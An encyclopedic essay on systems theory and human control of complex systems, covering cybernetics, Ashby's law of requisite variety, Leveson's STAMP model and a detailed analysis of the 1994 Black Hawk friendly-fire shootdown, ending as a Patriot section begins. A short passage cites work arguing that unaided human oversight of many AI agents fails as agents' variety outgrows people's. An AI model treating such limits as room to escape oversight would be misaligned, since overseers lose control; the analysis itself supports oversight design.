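# Systems theory and human control of complex sociotechnical systems

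## Control as a property of a whole system

Systems theory is the study of wholes whose behaviour depends on how their parts interact. It developed in biology and engineering in the 1930s and 1940s, and later writers applied it to management, accident investigation and military affairs. A system is a set of parts that affect one another and that an observer has reason to treat as one thing, such as a cell, a heating installation or an airline. A sociotechnical system is one in which people, machines, procedures and organisations together produce an outcome that none of them produces alone. Controlling such a system means keeping its behaviour within limits or steering it towards a goal. Systems theory treats control as something the whole system achieves or fails to achieve, with the person at the console contributing one part.

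### The operator and the loop

Most discussion of human control over machines starts with a human operator and a cycle of observing, deciding and acting that engineers call a loop. The operator is "in the loop" when the machine must wait for a human decision, "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while the operator watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" when no one can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate.

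Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop unhelpful and replace it with a causal one. An operator in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no decision without the operator's contribution. An operator on the loop is a switch, because the process produces decisions by default and the operator can prevent or change them. The two are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so doing nothing stops the action. At level 6, the computer carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time, so doing nothing permits the action.

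Even the causal version can mislead an investigator who looks at nothing else. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug. The nurse was in the loop in the strictest sense, since the injection would not have happened without the nurse. Suppose also that the two drugs come in nearly identical vials, that the pharmacy moved them into neighbouring drawers last week, that the ward is two nurses short and that the barcode scanner has not worked for a month. If the hospital dismisses the nurse, the next one will work under the same conditions. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* uses a nurse's medication error to make the same point about weapons. Anyone who looks only at what happens after a weapon is activated overlooks the people, often hundreds, who chose its targets, tested it and set its operating limits.

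A gate does not guarantee an independent judgement either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked participants to make pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number. The participants were lay people, so the size of the effect may be different among judges in a courtroom. The experiment does show that a process can require a person's decision even when that person adds little to it.

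### Where the ideas came from

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents systems theory as a response to the limits of an older method: taking a thing apart, studying the pieces and adding up the results. That method works when the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together and their interactions are simple, as in much of physics. A gas doesn't meet those conditions, but its molecules are so numerous and so alike that averages describe it well. Organisms, organisations and large pieces of software have too many interactions to study piece by piece and too much structure for averages to describe them well.

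The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy proposed that ideas then emerging in separate fields could form one general theory of systems. He distinguished closed systems, which settle into equilibrium, from open systems, whose exchanges with their surroundings can push them out of balance. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines. Its core idea was feedback, the information a controller gets back about what the process it controls is doing. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby then expressed the subject in elementary algebra. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that his purpose was to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism "of fearful complexity".

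Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London analysed people and machinery together. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described the effects of mechanisation in British coal mines. Small groups of miners had previously done the whole job of getting coal and decided among themselves who did what. The new "longwall" method divided the job into three shifts, each with one specialised task, so a shift that fell behind caused problems for the next, and no group was responsible for the complete cycle. Output was disappointing and absence rose. Tavistock researchers later found pits that used the same equipment with self-managing, multi-skilled teams and did better. The same machinery could be used with different ways of organising the work, and engineers who designed one without the other got poor results from both.

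The sociologist Charles Perrow applied similar thinking to disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow sorted technologies by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event forces the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures, each harmless alone, can combine into what Perrow called a system accident. He argued that such a system is hard to control because unforeseen interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central direction and strict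 obedience, and an organisation cannot easily have both. Perrow concluded that system accidents are inevitable in some technologies.

Leveson, an engineer, starts from similar accidents but is more hopeful. She treats safety as a control problem that designers and managers can solve well or badly. Her accident model, STAMP, builds on this idea and on the work of the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen.

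### Emergence and hierarchy

Leveson's argument depends on emergence. An emergent property belongs to a whole and has no meaning for its individual parts. An apple's shape, for example, has no meaning at the level of its cells. Leveson holds that safety is emergent and that reliability is not. An engineer can test a valve on a bench to measure how often it works as specified, but the test cannot show whether the valve is safe, because that depends on what flows through it and what the rest of the plant is doing. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre, but it is safe to fire only in the desert. A system can therefore cause a disaster even if every component, including every person, does what the specification requires.

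Emergent properties go together with hierarchy, in which each level limits what the level below may do. Control in this sense means imposing constraints. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parcel company. The company sets routes and schedules and pays a bonus for meeting a delivery target, and the driver decides how to drive within those limits. To adjust anything, the company needs reports from the levels below on deliveries, delays and faults. A slightly too generous bonus may lead to speeding across the whole fleet, and an investigator who studied only the driver in the latest crash would not find the reason.

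Some social theorists deny that this amounts to control. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argued in 2025 that political and social systems reproduce themselves by their own logic, so an outsider can disturb but never command them. The reply is that Watson and Brezovec instead recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, which is close to what the parcel company does. So the disagreement is partly about words. But the sceptics have a point about the degree of control, because constraints on people work through their own goals, and the result is less certain than when a motor turns a valve.

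### One control loop taken apart

The smallest complete example of a control loop is a heater and thermostat that keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setting and determines whether heat is needed. An actuator, the heater's switch, turns the heat on or off, and the room (the controlled process) warms up or cools down. The sensor then measures the new temperature, which closes the loop. Military officers often use a version by the American fighter pilot John Boyd, who divided the cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

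Leveson lists four conditions that any controller must meet, whether it is a device, a person or an organisation.

1. It has a goal. For the office, this is the temperature range.
2. It can act on the process. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails here, however good the thermostat.
3. It can observe the state of the process. A thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless.
4. It has a model of the process, which means some representation of the state the process is in and of what each action will do to it.

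The thermostat's model is a rule that heating raises the temperature. A person's model is richer and more fragile. Conant and Ashby formalized the requirement in a 1970 theorem whose title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. "Model" here means only a dependable match between the states of the process and the regulator's responses, so the theorem does not require a detailed inner picture. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield revisits the theorem with the tools of modern complexity science, which he regards as a revival of Wiener's programme.

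Many accidents happen when a controller's model of a process does not match the process itself. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, left the mooring believing that the car deck doors were shut. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's software interpreted a spurious sensor signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface. Both actions would have been correct if the model had been accurate. Better obedience or faster reactions would not have prevented either accident, but a door indicator on the bridge might have prevented the ferry from capsizing.

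Delay weakens a loop even when it meets all four conditions. The actuator may respond late, the process may take time to change, and the sensor may report only at intervals. For example, someone who turns up a slow shower, feels no change and turns it up further may be scalded when the hotter water arrives. In organisations, delays can last years, and feedback may never arrive. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had data from earlier flights on damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets. They had also long known that the second seal was not a dependable backup. Leveson recounts that this weakness in the second seal was never recorded in the database of the NASA centre concerned, and that the people who decided to launch did not know about it.

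### Requisite variety

A controller may meet the four conditions and still have too few responses for the disturbances it faces. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum number it needs. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. Ashby imagined a game in which one player picks a disturbance and the other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome of each pair. If D is the number of disturbances, R the number of responses and O the number of different outcomes that remain under the regulator's best play, then O is at least D divided by R. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

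Take eight disturbances and two responses.

| Disturbance | Outcome under response A | Outcome under response B | Regulator's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | A | a |
| 2 | b | a | B | a |
| 3 | c | d | A | c |
| 4 | d | c | B | c |
| 5 | e | f | A | e |
| 6 | f | e | B | e |
| 7 | g | h | A | g |
| 8 | h | g | B | g |

Four outcomes remain (a, c, e and g). The disturbances carry 3 bits, the responses remove 1, and 2 are left. No other choice of responses can leave fewer than four outcomes, because each outcome appears only once under a fixed response, so two responses can produce the same outcome for at most two of the eight disturbances. If only outcome a is acceptable, the regulator can counter two disturbances out of eight. Holding the result to a single outcome would take at least eight responses, and even eight would not be enough if the table were unfavourable.

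The proof's one assumption is that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any fixed response. This is often false. Thick walls, for example, even out swings in outdoor temperature before the thermostat has to do anything. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and escapes poison in a complicated environment, although it can only speed up or slow down its random movement. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the principle "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who take it for an empirical law may overlook good options. That seems right about the principle's logical status. The arithmetic is certain, but whether it applies to a given machine depends on how much of the disturbance the process absorbs by itself.

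For one person supervising a complex machine, the consequence is uncomfortable but narrower than some writers claim. A supervisor whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" can respond in only two ways. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which concerns companies that deploy many AI agents, states that human variety, multiplied by the amplification from tools and organisation, must at least equal the agents' variety at its peak, not just on average. It concludes that unaided oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially", because the agents' variety grows with their number and powers while a person's does not.

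That conclusion holds only where different situations need different treatment. A stop button violates Ashby's assumption because it gives many different malfunctions the same outcome, a stationary machine. Where stopping is safe, as with a lathe, one bit of control (run or stop) may be enough. For an aircraft in flight or a missile battery under attack, stopping is itself dangerous, so the conclusion still holds.

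Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in operation. A supervisor may be authorized to reject recommendations but almost never do so, because there are hundreds of cases in a shift and only seconds for each. Long periods of monitoring also weaken the ability to intervene. Schraagen cites two well-known findings from human-factors research: operators lose skills they no longer practise, and the better the automation is, the less able people are to take over when it fails.

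Most ways to restore the balance lie outside the moment of decision. Designers can cut the machine's variety by restricting where and when it may act. Managers can add people. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, first published in 1958, noted that a team of n people might handle perhaps n times as much as one person if someone organises it efficiently. People can also influence the machine before it acts. Baum and Laux describe a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, too fast for any driver to correct. Someone can still set the braking thresholds beforehand, check how the car behaves and adjust them again. People therefore control the range of stops the car will make, though not each individual stop.

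### Safe control and answerable control

"Control" has two meanings, and confusing them causes much of the disagreement about automated systems. Safe control means keeping a system within limits that prevent harm. Ashby described survival in these terms. A mouse that meets a cat has survived if it ends in a state we count as a living mouse, with its essential variables within their limits. This description does not refer to anyone's wishes. Answerable control means that a system follows the intentions of people who can direct it, explain what they did and bear responsibility for the result. The disputed standard of meaningful human control for weapons is largely an attempt to secure answerable control.

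Either kind of control can exist without the other. A sober, licensed driver who overtakes on a blind bend has answerable control of the car, since it goes where the driver intends and the driver is clearly answerable for it, but nothing keeps it clear of oncoming traffic. Conversely, a thermostat can hold an office at a comfortable 20 degrees on a setting that no present occupant chose, can explain or is able to change.

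A person can control an obedient system without being answerable for how they use it. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, compare a drug dealer's attack dog with a police dog. They define control as having enough influence over a situation to keep it in a region that the controlling agent prefers. The dealer and the police officer both have this kind of control, which the paper calls effective. The officer's control is also meaningful, which for Flemisch and colleagues involves social and ethical considerations. The officer's dog was selected and trained, and the officer answers to a police force and to the law.

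Armed forces commonly define control as authority over subordinate units, while engineers define it as getting a desired output from a process. Under the military definition, a commander can have full control even when reports arrive too late to act on. In recent work, Chin and colleagues cover both settings by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must not be something that would happen anyway, like the sunrise, and success must not be due to luck, like winning the lottery. They distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" that achieves it, and they require that the entity can change its goals later. Leveson's goal condition is weaker, since it requires only that a controller have a goal, whatever its origin. Staff who can monitor a machine but cannot change its goal may therefore have a flawless control loop and still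 lack control as Chin and colleagues define it.

Their definition does not require that anyone be answerable. An entity may be a person, a corporation, a loose community of researchers or even an AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, and some of these cannot be blamed or punished in any ordinary sense. For control to be answerable, the outcome must be traceable to particular people, though it may be traced to choices they made earlier. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver, who at the moment of the crash can neither perceive the road properly nor choose otherwise, but who is still to blame for drinking while knowing they would have to drive. By the same reasoning, whoever sets a machine's limits in advance may have to answer for an action that nobody could have stopped when it happened. But the drunk driver made both choices alone, whereas in a large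 organisation hundreds of people may have made the earlier choices, and few of them could foresee the result. An analysis that gives each of them a share of the cause may leave nobody with a large enough share to answer for the harm.

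## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the crews were experienced, and nearly all the equipment worked as designed. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002), Leveson, Allen and Storey used the accident to test STAMP, Leveson's model of how accidents happen. Leveson returned to it at greater length in *Engineering a Safer World*. The case suits such a test because earlier investigators had disagreed about it. Their accounts include an Air Force accident board's report, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, and books by the organisational scholar Scott Snook and by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown.

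### From radar contact to missile launch

After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition led by the United States protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq in Operation Provide Comfort. The coalition banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel, and its fighter jets patrolled this no-fly zone. US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies to Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq where the Army had its forward headquarters. An AWACS, a converted Boeing 707 with a large radar dome, directed the air traffic.

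On 14 April the helicopters were also carrying visitors. The departing Army commander at Zakhu was taking his replacement to meet Kurdish leaders, and the route led to Irbil, deep inside the zone.

1. The helicopters entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. About half an hour later they reported that they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil.
2. They then flew into mountains, where the AWACS lost their radar and IFF signals. (IFF, Identification Friend or Foe, is equipment that queries an aircraft by radio and expects a coded reply from friendly ones.) The AWACS surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen at their last known position. The senior director did not respond, and after 60 seconds the arrow disappeared.
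3. The two F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters had first done so. Their task was to search it for hostile aircraft before the rest of the day's flights arrived. A minute later an AWACS controller deleted the helicopters' symbol.
4. The lead F-15 pilot detected something low and slow. His IFF query in Mode I, a general identification code, brought no friendly reply. He reported the contact, and an AWACS controller answered "clean there", meaning that the controller saw nothing at that position.
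5. The pilot tried Mode IV, which is encrypted. His display showed a friendly reply for about one second and none for the next four or five. When he reported the contact again, a controller confirmed radar returns at that spot but did not mention that they might be friendly.
6. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters once at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above. He identified them as Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he saw two helicopters.
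7. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, made one last Mode I query without a reply, and fired. The wingman shot down the other helicopter. About seven minutes had passed since the first radar contact.

Leveson concedes that these events by themselves suggest something close to gross negligence by the pilots and the AWACS crew. But she argues that the events do not explain why so many protections failed on the same morning.

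### Accidents as failures of control

The basic unit in STAMP is the safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid a loss. In the shootdown, the constraint was that pilots must not fire at friendly aircraft. An accident happens when the people and devices responsible for a constraint do not enforce it, and the investigator tries to find out why. Older accident models describe a chain of events, each causing the next, and the investigator looks for a link that someone could have broken.

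Some controls are passive and work simply by being there. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the cable broke. Active controls require someone or something to detect a danger, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond in time. Almost every protection against friendly fire in the zone was active. The closest to a passive control was a rule that kept fighters above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400 feet, but it gave no protection once the F-15s descended to look at the helicopters.

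The second element of STAMP is the control structure, the hierarchy that enforces these constraints. In this case it ran from the President and the Secretary of Defense through the US commander in Europe to the task force that ran Provide Comfort. Below the task force were separate Army and Air Force headquarters, then the officers aboard the AWACS, and finally the pilots. The third element is the process model, a controller's model of the process being controlled. A general needs one as much as a pilot does, but the general's model covers whether units are trained and informed rather than where each aircraft is.

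Control can fail in four ways: a controller does not give a necessary command, gives an unsafe one, gives a sound one at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time, or gives one that the level below does not carry out. To find out why control failed, the investigator checks each part of the control loop for the flaws in this table. The examples in the table come from other accidents and from everyday operations.

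| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong input from above | The controller receives bad instructions or none | A manager issues unsafe work procedures |
| Inadequate control algorithm | The procedure was unsuitable from the start, or conditions changed and it did not | The Ariane 5 rocket flew a new trajectory with guidance software from Ariane 4 |
| Wrong process model | The controller's picture does not match the process | Airline pilots near Cali took "R" for the wrong radio beacon |
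| Missing or misleading feedback | Nothing corrects the picture | Indicators showed that power had reached a valve, not that the valve had moved |
| Failed channel or execution | A sound command does not arrive or has no effect | An actuator breaks or loses power |
| Poor coordination | Two controllers give conflicting commands, or each relies on the other | In 2002 two airliners collided over Germany after a cockpit device and a ground controller gave opposite advice |

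When analyzing people's actions, Leveson also considers the context in which they work, such as fatigue, rivalry or habits of speech. In STAMP, the cause of an accident is the state of the whole control structure rather than a "root cause", and Leveson expects to find contributions at nearly every level.

### Radios and codes

At the lowest level, the fighter and helicopter crews faced several obstacles to talking to each other. The helicopters were using the "en route" frequency, meant for travel to and from the zone, while the fighters had changed to the zone's own frequency. The fighters also had HAVE QUICK II radios, which defeat jamming by changing frequency many times a second. One helicopter had an older, incompatible version. The other had HAVE QUICK II, but the Air Force headquarters had refused to supply the codes needed to synchronise it because not all Army helicopters had the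 equipment. Mountains also blocked line-of-sight radio signals.

Leveson points out that an investigator who wants to prevent another accident has to consider the crews' different radio frequencies, because new radios would not help crews who were still on different frequencies. The frequencies can be ignored when assigning blame, since the crews could not have talked even on the same one.

The helicopters were transmitting the Mode I identification code for flights outside the zone, and the president of the accident board concluded that this was why the F-15s received no Mode I reply. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the congressional audit office, GAO, rejected that conclusion. An Air Force task force had determined that, with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have displayed a Mode I reply whatever code the helicopters sent. The AWACS was receiving friendly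 replies from the helicopters at the same time.

Nobody has explained the Mode IV result. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive first reply. Nine days later, he said it had lasted a second and attributed it to an anomaly in the system. The IFF equipment is therefore the only possible exception to the statement that everything worked.

### What the pilots knew

The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The daily flight order listed the Black Hawks but gave their times only as "as required", because the Army's plans changed from day to day. Fighter pilots were supposed to get the details by radio from the AWACS. Just before entering the zone, the lead pilot checked in with the Airborne Command Element (ACE), the air commander's representative aboard the AWACS, and was told that nothing had changed since his briefing. When he then reported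 a radar contact, an AWACS controller replied "clean there", meaning that the controller saw no aircraft at that location.

His training did not help him correct this picture. The helicopter photographs that Air Force pilots studied came from the Army and were taken from the ground. None showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks these two carried, which looked rather like the weapons on a Hind's stub wings. Other pilots who re-created the pass for the accident board could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags painted on each one.

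The fighter pilots' false picture of the situation explains why they misidentified the helicopters better than it explains why they fired so quickly. Standing orders required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the ACE, a rule commanders had written to slow such encounters down. Pilots were also supposed to consider whether the aircraft might be lost, in distress or flown by defectors. Even if the helicopters had been Hinds, they could have belonged to Turkey, a coalition member. They were flying slowly and threatened nobody. The officer directing the day's mission from the ground told GAO that the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could have left the zone.

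Leveson and colleagues list several possible reasons for the haste. Briefings had simplified the rules of engagement, which govern when a pilot may fire. F-16 fighters were due 10 to 15 minutes later, and the task force commander thought the F-15 pilots wanted to get the kill first. Leveson and colleagues do not choose among these explanations, because the pilots were facing possible criminal charges and their accounts changed.

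The evidence in GAO's review makes it less likely that the pilots simply did not know the rules. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an ACE who ordered them to break off an intercept. The director of air operations then told the F-15 representative that the ACE's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting, but officials said the ruling was well known among the fighter crews. The accident board also had evidence that both pilots had read the order about reporting.

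### Aboard the AWACS

The AWACS crew had the information that the pilots lacked, but it was divided among several people. An en route controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and a second controller handled those inside it. The two controllers handed fighters over to each other at the border but usually did not do this for helicopters, probably because helicopters spent so little time in the zone that two handovers seemed a waste. So the controller responsible for the zone did not know that the Black Hawks were in it.

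The en route controller did know, but thought they were still close to the border. He had heard "Lima" but did not know which town it meant. After the accident he found the list of code names in another part of the aircraft.

The crew had a sensible reason for deleting the helicopters' symbol. At his court-martial, the senior director explained that commanders on the ground saw the same display live. A symbol no longer attached to a signal would have shown them helicopters where there might be none. Deleting it kept the display accurate but also removed the crew's last visible reminder that friendly helicopters were in the area.

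Responsibility for unknown aircraft was just as confused. The surveillance staff believed their job stopped at the 36th parallel, while the controllers believed the surveillance staff covered the whole area. The controllers' view matched Air Force regulations. The ACE heard the intercept develop and was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap. He expected the pilots to ask him before they fired. Leveson cites the French researcher Jacques Leplat, who found that accidents cluster where two controllers share a process or where their areas meet, and both were true of the northern edge of the no-fly zone.

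The crew was also poorly prepared. This was its first day working together, and it had done only one of the two required simulator sessions. Some members missed that session, which used out-of-date maps and a list of friendly aircraft that omitted Black Hawks. According to the board president's opinion, reprinted in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the crew's commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified. Planners expected that new crews would not know local practice, so they had put experienced instructors on board for each crew's first flight. But one instructor was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area to read and sleep.

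### Two chains of command

The Air Force headquarters had tactical control of every aircraft in the zone, meaning it could direct their movements. It had operational control, the wider authority to command units and assign them tasks, only over Air Force aircraft. The Army headquarters had operational control of the Black Hawks. The two chains of command met only at the commander of the whole task force.

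Communication between the Army and the Air Force was weak and had worsened. In September 1991 the mission changed and the task force was reorganised. The officer who had coordinated the two headquarters left, and nobody took over his duties or updated the operations plan. Leveson, using a term from Leplat, calls this asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it do not. By 1994 the Army's weekly schedules were too vague for the Air Force to plan with, and its daily updates came too late. No one from the helicopter unit had attended the Air Force's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

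The standing order barred coalition aircraft from entering the zone until fighters had searched it. The Black Hawks had official permission to go in earlier because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody told the F-15 pilots or the AWACS crews about this exception. A pilot who knew only the written rule had good reason to think that any aircraft he met on the first flight of the day was hostile.

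The helicopters' radio frequency is the clearest example of working upwards through the levels. Under the written order, the Black Hawk crews made a mistake by not changing to the zone's frequency. The en route controller, however, never told them to change. Higher up, the task force commander testified that his staff had told him the Black Hawks used the en route frequency as a safety measure, because they did not have the new radios.

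The measure could work only if the fighter pilots had a way to reach the helicopters. For other aircraft without HAVE QUICK, the same standing order listed the types for which F-15 pilots had to switch their radios to the ordinary mode. The Black Hawk was not on the list. The crew's apparent carelessness was therefore part of an incomplete safety measure.

The commander had reason to believe that coordination was working. He often rode as a passenger in the Black Hawks, and it seemed to him that the AWACS was following them. He also flew F-16s and saw helicopter schedules at the F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. In fact, the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low. The head of the F-15 squadron, whose pilots normally flew high, had not. A formal audit might have revealed this difference, but the task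 force had none.

### Practical drift

Snook, himself an Army officer, offered a different explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called it practical drift, the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure while nothing goes wrong. Planners write rules for units that depend closely on one another. In daily work the units depend on one another much less, so the rules seem clumsy and each unit replaces them with habits that suit its own task. New arrivals learn these habits as the normal way to work. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly depend on one another again, because each acts on its own habits and assumes that the others are still following the original rules.

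Leveson and colleagues agree with much of this. They also describe a gradual move towards more efficient but less safe practice, and their main example is that the en route controller never handed over the helicopters. They disagree on a detail with Snook, who attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that kept the two controllers from sitting side by side as usual. Leveson and colleagues reply that the en route controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat together.

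A larger difference between practical drift and STAMP is that drift requires a rule to depart from, and several of the worst flaws did not involve breaking one. The task force never wrote procedures for AWACS crews handling helicopters in the zone. The Black Hawks' early entry was an official exception, and the commander knew about their radio frequency. Nobody had coordinated these decisions, and stricter obedience to the written rules by the AWACS crew would not have fixed that. Practical drift better explains why sensible people saw nothing wrong, while STAMP is more helpful for finding which orders and reports were missing.

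Both explanations assume that practice looked safe until an unusual day, but the evidence for this is mixed. Leveson and colleagues write that the helicopters normally stayed within a few miles of the border, while Leveson writes in the later book that they had often flown as far as Irbil during the previous three years. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and they asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown. At least one warning had therefore been passed upwards without leading to any change, which is a different failure from a lack of feedback.

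### How much the method adds

The official investigation also used a chain of events. The board's president traced the accident from the task force's unclear guidance, through the poor integration of Army flights and the AWACS crew's confusion, to the pilots' errors. STAMP therefore does not deserve credit for discovering that organisations matter.

The chain of events does not explain how the events were connected. It records that the helicopters were on a different frequency and could not hear the fighters. Training the crews to switch frequencies, the easy remedy this suggests, would have failed because the F-15s would still have been using radios that the helicopters could not follow. The STAMP analysis shows this because it traces a channel from end to end and includes the orders that govern each end. It also covers feedback, such as the commander's misleading experience in the F-16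 briefings, which is not an event in the chain but helps explain why the other flaws lasted.

The trial was a limited test of the method, however, because Leveson and colleagues worked from evidence others had gathered. The accident board had already interviewed 137 witnesses and filled 25 volumes, and an official who knew its report counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The analysis showed that STAMP can organize a rich record, but not that an investigator using it would have gathered better evidence. Most of the practical remedies also came before the analysis. Within days of the shootdown, commanders had put helicopter flight times in the daily order, arranged radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades.

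Hindsight affects a STAMP analysis as much as any other. One of Leveson's constraints is that pilots must know at all times who is in the zone and whether they should be there. Any friendly-fire accident would violate this constraint, and so might many uneventful flights. If an accident is by definition a failure of control, no accident could count against the model, so its value has to lie in the particular flaws it helps to find. Some of those flaws look serious only because the outcome is known. An unanswered arrow on a screen, for example, may have been an ordinary event. To judge whether it was a danger sign, an investigator would need to know how often it happened on days without an accident, and neither analysis gives that figure.

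The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Leveson's general diagram of a control structure has Congress at the top and includes the organisations that design and build equipment. The Black Hawk analysis begins with the President and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and deals mostly with operations. It includes shrinking defence budgets as background to the AWACS crew's poor training, not as decisions that controllers might have made differently. It also includes the incompatibility between two services' radios, but little about who bought them and why. With a wider boundary, the budget decisions or the radio purchases could have been findings.

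The flaws an analysis identifies also depend on its sources. Leveson's book uses the same method as the 2002 paper and has the same lead author, but it adds the charges that the F-15 pilots went below their altitude limit without permission and left the AWACS exposed. Both charges come from Piper's book.

### What happened to the individuals

The accident board reported in May 1994. The task force commander and the supervisor of the AWACS missions lost their posts when the board's findings became public in July, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Two Air Force commands then examined the conduct of 14 officers.

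Of the two pilots, only the wingman faced charges, which included negligent homicide. The case depended on the order of two radio calls. If the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman said "Tally two", he had in effect released the wingman from the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The investigating officer thought this order was more likely and recommended dropping the charges. The accident board had concluded the opposite. Both pilots received letters of reprimand.

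The officer who reviewed the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges for a different reason, arguing that the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". Five officers aboard the AWACS faced charges of dereliction of duty, but only the senior director went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. Most of the other officers under examination received letters of varying severity.

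In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff decided that several officers' performance evaluations had not reflected their failures. He barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no sign that senior commanders had improperly influenced the legal process, but the Defense Department did not let GAO's investigators interview the officers who had made the decisions.

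GAO also found that the accident board had left out the pilots' duty to report to the ACE. The board's senior legal adviser said that the ACE already knew about the intercept, and that contacting him "may not have been common practice" because the operation had decayed so far. Partly because of this decay, the board had concentrated on failures of command. GAO did not dispute the board's overall account of the cause, but thought the missing information could have influenced the later disciplinary decisions. In this case, attention to the wider system helped keep a question about the two pilots out of the official record.

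Leveson rightly accepts that STAMP will probably be of little use in lawsuits. She also argues that the more one knows about an accident, the harder it is to hold one person responsible. That is true of the helicopter crews, whose apparent errors largely disappear once the orders issued above them are considered, but not of the F-15 pilots. Further investigation revealed the earlier intercept, the ruling that followed it and the time the pilots had to spare, and each makes their decision to fire without asking harder to excuse.

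## The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado

In the 1994 shootdown, a fighter pilot looked at two helicopters and misidentified them. In 2003, a US Army crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet without seeing it. The crew worked from symbols on a screen in a Patriot air defence battery, whose software had labelled the aircraft as an incoming missile. They could still have held fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the Patriot system.

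### Software and crew in a Patriot battery

The US Army fielded Patriot in 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted it for ballistic missiles as well. A battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with two operators. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the work is shared. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems.

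1. The radar detects an object. Software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, and puts a symbol on the screen.
2. The operators add what they know from outside the battery, such as where friendly aircraft should be.
3. They judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow them to fire.
4. The battery fires or holds fire.

In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator is a gate in the first mode and a switch in the second. In both modes, the software makes the first identification, and the operators can abort a missile in flight.

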